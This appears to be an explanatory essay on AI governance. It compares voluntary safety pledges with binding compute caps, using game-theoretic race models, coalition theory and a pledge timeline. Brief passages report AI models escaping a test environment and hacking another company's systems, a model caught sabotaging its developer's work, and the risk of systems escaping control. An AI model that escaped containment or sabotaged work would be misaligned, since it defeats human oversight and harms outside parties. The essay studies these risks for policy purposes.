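# Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Pledges with Periodic Review Compared with Binding Limits on Training Compute

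## Voluntary pledges and binding limits: what is being compared

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many of the people who build these models consider them dangerous, citing risks that range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to systems that escape control and pursue goals nobody intended. There are two main ways to restrain the companies. Developers can make voluntary pledges, which are public commitments that no law or treaty requires them to make or keep, and accept periodic review. A review is a scheduled check of what they promised and what they did, after which they may revise the pledges. Alternatively, governments can impose a binding limit, which is a legally enforceable ceiling on the computation used to train a model or on the model's capabilities.

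Voluntary pledges by AI companies have a record going back to 2023, but no government has put a binding ceiling on AI training into force. The magazine Nautilus reported in late 2026 that the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Estimates of what a ceiling would achieve therefore have to rely on formal models, experiments, and the history of treaties and industry programs in other fields.

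### Training compute, and why regulators look at it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At full rated speed, 25,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 13 weeks. Chips in a large cluster never reach that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If GPT-4's chips averaged a third of it, the training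 run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Frontier runs have since grown well past that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and it put the largest run then known, for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra on newer hardware, and its president, Greg Brockman, described this as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

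Compute's physical properties make it attractive to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. A published algorithm can be copied for free, and the paper notes that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, owners can cut off users, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time. Training a frontier model also takes thousands of these chips, in a building that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity.

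A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands made the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. Those market shares are some years old, but the statistician William Fithian described much the same bottlenecks to Nautilus in late 2026, and added a single German supplier of precision optics. Few developers can afford very large training runs, so a rule that applies only to those runs does not affect universities and small firms. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

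Compute is only a proxy for what regulators care about. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields more capability each year. Researchers call compute adjusted for this improvement "effective compute". Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work on a model after its main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A limit on operations therefore does not cap capability, and a government that wanted to cap it would have to lower the limit over time or measure capability directly.

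### A ladder of four regimes

There are intermediate arrangements between complete freedom and a hard ceiling on training compute, and they are often confused with one another in public debate. Ranking them by how binding they are helps to distinguish them.

The least binding commitment is a company's own frontier safety policy, which the company writes, interprets and can rewrite. In it, the developer says which model capabilities call for which safeguards, or for stopping. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out additional safeguards for models that reach specified capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

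A joint voluntary pledge with review adds other signatories and a later check on what they have done. Several developers accept the same text, often at an event hosted by a government, so outsiders can judge them all by the same commitments. The review can be quite limited. For example, the 16 companies that made a pledge at Seoul in 2024 were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which at least gave critics a deadline and a document to look for.

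The next type of policy sets a trigger threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties but may continue training. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had one at 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

Trigger thresholds and caps are both written into law as a number of FLOP, but exceeding a trigger threshold is legal and only brings extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, a developer may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the Act's threshold, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report incidents. These duties may take some time and money. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter" to identify models for closer scrutiny. They argue that compute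 alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs, because it is too crude a measure of risk.

A compute cap is a binding limit that makes any training run above a set amount of compute unlawful, however carefully the developer conducts it. So far, caps exist only as proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing one through physical limits on how chips connect to each other. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, with more than two dozen co-authors, have proposed going further with a pause of about ten years, during which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models.

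Binding limits can also target something other than the size of a training run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sketches a rule under which companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would reduce the research share, the fraction of a developer's compute that goes into making models more capable, to about 5 percent. The same group considers a legal ceiling on estimated risk.

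The ladder ranks regimes by how binding they are, not by how strict they are. Developers could voluntarily adopt a strict speed limit, and a legislature could enact a cap so high that no planned training run would reach it.

### Three measures of reduction

Comparing what the regimes achieve requires a common definition of reduction, which here means how far a stated measure falls below what it would have been without the commitment. In an industry where training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that only triples its compute has made a reduction, but a pledge to do what the developer would have done anyway produces none.

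A comparison may use the pace of capability gains, the amount of training compute, or the estimated risk of catastrophe as its measure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a formal model in which these do not move together. In the baseline, a lab puts half its compute into capability research and takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the research share to 25 percent adds about four months, for a total of 22.1.

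That figure is modest because of two assumptions. The first is that a lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more compute when it reaches each later stage. The second is that the rate of progress rises only with the square root of research compute, so halving the share of compute used for research at a given moment slows progress by about 29 percent.

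Risk can fall without a limit on speed. In the model, a rule that raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, without otherwise changing the race, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule restricting research equally for every developer would lower it to 4.1 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where it is a judgment rather than a measurement, so the differences between these figures deserve more attention than the figures themselves.

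Slowing down could make things worse if all the danger came from having a capable model in use and none from training a stronger one, because delay could then prolong people's exposure to that model. AI Futures Project makes the related point that when a company catches a model sabotaging its work, the useful response is to withdraw that model, which a general slowdown does not do.

Most pledges so far address risk without limiting pace or compute. Developers have promised safety practices such as testing, security, published frameworks and audits, and a company could keep nearly all of these promises and still train its next model on schedule. The closest to an exception is a conditional promise in the Seoul text not to develop or deploy a system whose risks the company cannot sufficiently mitigate, but it specifies no amount of compute or length of delay.

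Part of the reason may be legal. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as an unlawful restriction of output. The firm says a judge would take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable.

### From the 2023 commitments to the White House Accord

The main joint steps, and the calls for a slowdown that came between them, run as follows.

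- July and September 2023: the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments on safe and secure AI from seven leading companies and then from eight more, among them IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, according to the White House announcement that Longterm Wiki reproduces.
- May 2024: 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.
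- 28 July 2026: employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day.
- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

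Calls to slow AI development are older than the pledges. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts urged all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the idea had made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones.

By July 2026, people inside the companies were making the call themselves. Amodei signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The letter had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,324 at a later one that the programmer Simon Willison noted. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems.

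In *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow development yet. Some coverage overstated this request. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had urged the US government to slow the pace of AI.

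They also did not agree on what the brakes should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them added. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in.

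### Free-riding and the origin of "pledge and review"

The signatories did agree that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term "prisoner's dilemma" for this situation, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. If one developer slows down, any fall in the risk of catastrophe benefits its rivals as much as itself, but only that developer is put at a competitive disadvantage. A rival that takes the benefit without slowing down is free-riding.

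The phrase "pledge and review" comes from climate policy, which has the same structure. Japan proposed the idea in 1991, during the talks that led to the UN climate convention. Governments first tried the stricter Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for industrialized countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own target, reports on it, and submits a new one every five years. The hope is that nearly every country will join if it can choose its own effort, and that repeated review will then increase that effort. Paris reviewers have an advantage over reviewers of AI pledges because most climate targets can be converted, with some work, into tons of emissions, which can be added up and compared with a goal. With the AI pledges made so far, a reviewer can establish whether a company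 published its framework or hired an auditor, but there is no promised number of months or FLOP to add up.

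## Why competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose

Free-riding explains why a developer may refuse to slow down alone, but not how much faster competitors will go than if they chose a speed together. Gan uses a formal model with assumed inputs to calculate the difference. Because the inputs are assumed, the model is most useful for separating the reasons to race. Separating them matters because a commitment may remove one reason but not the others.

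### The parts of the model

Three identical developers work through the 18-month period described earlier, which ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists. Each devotes a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. It chooses that division at the start and keeps to it.

A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the profits of all three. Part of the danger comes from using a capable model and grows with every month of exposure. The rest comes from training stronger models with unknown properties. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. In the baseline, one year of this research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A slower developer therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, although it spends more months exposed on the way.

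Gan adds up this danger as cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the baseline's 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Reducing H by 0.01 raises the chance of survival by about 1 percent of its current value. A developer that cares only about expected profit would give up 1 percent of its profits for that reduction, so Gan can state hazard and profit both in percent per month.

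The reward for speed is a commercial prize that one developer wins, on top of the ordinary business that all of them keep if they survive. The prize's share of the industry's value, π, is half in the baseline. Arriving first raises a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a developer with a year's lead over each of two rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three arrive together. Developers also discount later profits at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

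### When one more month of delay is worth it

Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard when every developer arrives one month later. Under a common rule, nobody gains or loses ground in the contest for the prize. The month costs each developer only the discount, so they would jointly accept it whenever

V > r.

Now suppose that one of N developers considers delaying alone. Its own work accounts for one Nth of the hazard, so its delay lowers the total by only V/N. It pays the discount r and also falls behind its rivals. From an even start, a month's delay lowers its chance of the prize by about κ(N − 1)/N², which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value. Delay pays only if V/N exceeds r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

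V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. A racing developer therefore accepts another month only if V is above about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, V would only have to be above 0.25 percent, so the racing developer's threshold is 33 times as high.

At the speed where the race settles, each developer would gain as much as it lost by slowing down alone. If one developer took an extra month, everyone's hazard would fall by 2.75 percent and that developer would lose 2.75 percent, with 0.25 percent due to discounting and 2.5 percent due to worse odds of winning the prize. If all three took the extra month together, the hazard would fall by 8.25 percent and each would lose only the 0.25 percent from discounting.

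### How much risk the race adds

Gan's results for the baseline, and for some changes to it, are as follows.

| Situation | Research share | Months to the end of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three racing, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
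| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The speed that the developers would choose jointly is close to a standstill, and it delays the most capable systems by more than four years. It is also chosen only to maximize the developers' own profits. Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would gain from better models. A common rule limited to a delay of at most one year removes 28 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Much of the common rule's apparent effect on risk therefore depends on a delay that governments might not accept.

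Developers race because each ignores the share of the danger that falls on others and each wants to win the prize. Removing the prize motive alone closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers first take full account of the danger they create, risk falls to 33 percent, and then removing the prize motive closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so the share attributed to the prize motive depends on which cause is removed first, and neither figure is the true share. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 percent.

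Complete openness would remove both forces. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move all of them toward danger together. In Gan's model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, which restores part of the motive to race. These releases also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

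### Why safety pledges leave the race running

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, Gan describes a simple "safety floor" rule that moves compute from customers to safety research and does not restrict capability research. In a race, though, developers can respond to the rule by doing more capability research.

The hurdle in the racing condition, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, does not depend on safety effort, so it stays at 8.3 percent whatever developers promise about safety. A safety pledge instead lowers V, because once developers know more about safety, an extra month of delay removes less hazard. That makes delay less worthwhile, so developers speed up.

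| Safety share of every developer | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row, safety and research use all the compute, leaving none for paying customers. No real company could run that way for long, so the model probably overestimates how much developers would speed up.

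Gan also tests what happens if safety research becomes more productive, which is perhaps closer to what a good audit would achieve. A 25 percent improvement would cut risk from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed. But they respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so risk falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tests, faster racing offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

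Most of the gain therefore remains. Raising the safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent lowers risk by 21 points, not far short of the 28 points from a common rule limited to a year's delay. A safety pledge could lower risk considerably if it shifted that much compute to safety, but the White House Accord, to which Gan applies these results, does not commit its signatories to any share.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

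The model assumes that developers race hard. Gan set κ to make them choose a 50 percent research share, so the 8.3 percent hurdle is the incentive needed to explain that speed, not evidence that the incentive exists. Measuring how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company would help a great deal. If a head start mattered half as much, racing developers would put 8 percent of their compute into research and risk would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and risk would be 81 percent.

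The results also depend on the assumed level of danger. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule now lowers risk to 3.8 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The prize motive explains 44 percent of that gap on average, down from 65 percent, so the developers' neglect of harm to others becomes the larger cause.

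The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and neglect of others' losses are then enough to push developers past a 50 percent research share, and no positive value of κ can bring them back. This is a concern because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, below that threshold. However, those estimates do not assume a full-speed race and would presumably be higher if they did.

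The calibration also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more danger and delay is worth less. Neither failure means that the prize no longer rewards speed. With κ held at 0.075, developers facing a 9- or 12-month period race at the 95 percent limit.

The model also assumes that developers earn nothing from customers during the race. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan instead gives serving customers a value that rises with both the compute available to them and the quality of the AI model. Such revenue would encourage developers to shift compute from research to customers today, but it would also reward research that produces better models, so its net effect on a race is unclear.

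The other simplification is that each developer picks one research share and never changes it. A developer therefore cannot slow down on the condition that its rivals do, or speed up to punish a rival that breaks a promise. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. That conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, and models without it produce a different result.

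### Can danger restrain a race by itself?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their development speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

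The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarize as a single "effective hazard":

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race. The danger is smaller than the extra profit growth they get from racing together, so they have no reason to want a slower pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves. A firm does best by matching what its rival does.
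- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can sustain itself but universal racing cannot, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing for a while.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. By their formulas, two evenly matched firms that keep pace with safety each get a payoff of 0.40 per unit of initial profit, while two that race each get about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. Both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing alone. Once both have slowed down, the threat of a race is enough to keep them at that pace without a law or fine.

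*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt a developer equally whoever caused it, the developer faces the same loss whether it races or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. Only the fear of coming second does, so greater danger doesn't slow anyone down.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much one developer's restraint reduces the danger. Restraint does not help if a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader alone determines how far capability is ahead of safety, so a pause by the leader reduces the danger immediately. In Gan's model, each of three developers controls a third of the hazard, so one developer's restraint can reduce only part of it.

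*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with simpler mathematics. Two players each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If one pauses, the other can build alone, with probability 1 − q of a win worth W and probability q of doom, a loss of D. Pausing too is better whenever qD is greater than (1 − q)W. For a player who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is better once q exceeds 10 percent. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

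Remarks by company leaders fit this description better than they fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer would rather keep going while the others stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Such statements are easy to make, however, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

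### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race, which has no variable for speed. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

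In this model, n teams compete without knowing anyone's skill, including their own. Each team chooses a safety level s, the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times the size of the cut, where μ measures how much skill matters relative to safety. Winning is worth se more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The benefit and harm to the team balance at s = μ/(en). When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case removes the danger.

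Later models mostly agree that extra competitors add danger, but for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In Gan's model, each developer brings its own compute, so a new entrant adds resources as well as competition.

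Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also give a reason for caution about binding limits. Giving each firm more resources always makes the system arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make the system safer, because firms spend part of those resources on safety. Restricting resources in such a market could therefore delay the system but make it more dangerous.

The sharpest conflict concerns the effect of information about rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. In the two-team example above, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result by showing that rivals cut corners when they learn they are close in capability but compete less when they learn they are far apart.

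In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness usually helps, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival responds. When such hiding is possible and the danger is intermediate, restraint survives only if the hidden period is short enough. Armstrong's result differs because the teams in that model choose once, so they can use information only to judge how hard to race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can make their restraint conditional on what they see. However, in *Racing to Ruin*, when firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop, faster detection can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

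### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each additional round. The leader won 100 units of experimental currency.

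Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to 60 percent in one group and 90 percent in another. The researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make players more careful and that a player's general taste for risk would influence the choice, but the data supported neither prediction. Players in a third group, added later with a maximum of 10 percent, behaved differently, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One figure caption reports more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regression estimates suggest less.

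The opponent's behavior mattered more. In the simpler regressions, a player whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had roughly 2.3 times the odds of doing the same. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another.

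These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers caution against reading them as cause and effect. Players' tendency to match their opponents fits Fudenberg and Koh's conditional firms better than Gan's fixed shares. The experiment does not test the other half of Gan's explanation, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

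## How many developers must join, and what wider membership costs

A developer worried about the race can always slow down alone, and Gan's model estimates how much this reduces the risk of catastrophe. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the share that all three would choose jointly, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a common rule imposed the same cut on everyone, the probability would fall to 6 percent. By Gan's calculation, the lone developer achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. Milder cuts achieve about the same proportion.

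| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer does this | Risk if all three do | One developer's part of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained developer's own work. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk under the model's formula would be 61 percent, so their response removes only another four percentage points. They respond because one competitor is no longer in contention. Each rival now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so another month's lead adds less to its expected profits.

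Gan shows that when one of N developers slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each developer keeps anyway. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. With three developers the cutoff is 3, which is also the ratio in the baseline, so rivals there do not respond to a slight slowdown by one developer.

With Gan's inputs in the model's payoff formula, a developer that restrains itself alone also lowers its own expected profits by about a fifth. The whole industry is more likely to survive, but the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Each rival's expected profits more than double.

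Suppose that all three promise to hold their research at 0.06 percent. Everyone's expected profits more than triple compared with the race, but each developer can see that it would gain by breaking the promise. A developer that secretly returned to a 5 percent research share would finish about three years ahead of the others and have an 88 percent chance of the prize. Its expected profits would rise by around 70 percent, while the two that kept their word would lose about half of theirs. At the slow joint pace, another month of delay reduces the danger by far less than a competing developer would require to accept that delay, so the developers in Gan's model would not keep a voluntary pledge on speed.

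### Which coalitions hold together

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties for three decades. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models agreements that no third party can enforce. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) treats a coalition as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members decide together what to do, and each outsider decides for itself.

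In a simple example, six equal developers can each provide one unit of restraint or none. Each unit lowers its maker's payoff by 1 and gives all six developers, including the maker, a benefit of 0.3. A developer that acts alone loses 0.7, while six that act together gain 0.8 each. The table gives the payoffs when every coalition member restrains itself, for benefits of 0.3 and 0.6.

| Members | Each member (benefit 0.3) | Each outsider (benefit 0.3) | Each member (benefit 0.6) | Each outsider (benefit 0.6) |
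|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | – | 2.6 | – |

At a benefit of 0.3, the stable coalition has exactly four members. Three members would each lose 0.1 by restraining themselves, so they would do better to stop. Four members gain 0.2 each, and none would leave, because the remaining three would then stop restraining themselves and everyone would get nothing. No outsider would join the four, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5.

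The coalition's size is generally the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here 1/0.3 is about 3.33, so the coalition has four members. If the benefit doubles to 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.67 and the coalition shrinks to two. Restraint is now worthwhile for two members on their own, so a third can leave without the agreement collapsing.

When there is more to gain from cooperation, fewer members join and they secure a smaller share of the possible gain. If the benefit is 0.3, four of six potential members join and secure two-thirds of the possible gain. If it is 0.6, only two join, and they secure a third of a much larger gain. All six would join only if the benefit were 0.2 or less, when full cooperation would be worth little. For AI, this suggests that a voluntary coalition would be small if one developer's restraint greatly reduced the danger to all.

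The result depends on what a departing member expects the others to do. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes models in which members anticipate where the departures would end. Suppose the benefit is 0.6 and all six developers have joined. If one leaves, a second will gain by leaving too, and the departures stop when four members remain. The first to leave would end up with 2.4 instead of 2.6, so it stays. At a benefit of 0.3, the departures also stop at four remaining members, but leaving pays 1.2 instead of 0.8, so the coalition of six breaks up. With foresight, then, a larger benefit can keep all six in, the reverse of Barrett's result. Much would depend on whether a developer believed that its exit would lead others to leave.

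Barrett's test also gives a surprising result for Gan's race. In the next table, each developer either shows restraint by choosing the 0.06 percent research share or does not, and expected profits in the full race are set at 100. Gan reports the risks with zero, one and three restrained developers. The risk with two, and all the profits, are calculated from Gan's formulas and inputs.

| Restrained developers | Research share of the others | Probability of catastrophe | Expected profits, each restrained developer | Expected profits, each other developer |
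|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | – | 100 |
| 1 | 35% | 57% | 80 | 210 |
| 2 | 3–5% | 16–19% | 170–180 | 570 |
| 3 | – | 6% | 330 | – |

Two restrained developers achieve over 80 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. The remaining developer is so far ahead that it is nearly sure of the prize and has little reason to hurry. It will not join, because joining would cut its expected profits from 570 to 330. The two members will not leave as long as the pledge lapses when one of them withdraws, since each would then be back in the race with expected profits of 100. Treaties often contain a clause of this kind, which lets them take effect only once a set number of countries have ratified them.

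On these numbers, Gan goes too far in concluding that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every developer. This assumes that developers keep their pledges. The number of capable rivals outside the pledge matters more than the number of members, because an outsider has nobody to race unless there is a second outsider.

### Asking for less so that more will join

A coalition can attract members by asking less of them. In Barrett's model, developers either restrain themselves or do not, while the model in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) lets each party choose how much to promise. Harstad's model assumes that each unit of effort benefits every other party equally and that the cost of effort rises with its square.

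A party's promise depends on the weight, w, that it gives to the other parties' gains. Harstad assumes that w was 1 in the Kyoto talks, meaning that members counted one another's gains in full, because each government's concessions were conditional on everyone else's. Under pledge and review, each party writes its own promise, and w is lower. It is still above zero because a party that fears the others may reject or delay the deal will add a little to its pledge to get them to accept it.

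With m members, each promises an amount proportional to w(m − 1). For a given membership, a lower weight therefore means smaller pledges and less benefit for everyone. But smaller pledges also make membership cheaper. A member prefers staying to free-riding as long as

m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

At w = 1 only three parties will join, and at w = 0.5 five will. In the largest possible coalition, w(m − 1) always equals 2. Each member of the larger coalition promises as much as each member of the smaller one, because it gives each partner's gains less weight but has more partners. Pledge and review therefore does better in this model as long as there are more parties to recruit.

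Frontier AI reaches that point quickly. With six possible members, the formulas give the following, in arbitrary units.

| Weight on others' gains | Members | Each pledge | Total restraint | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
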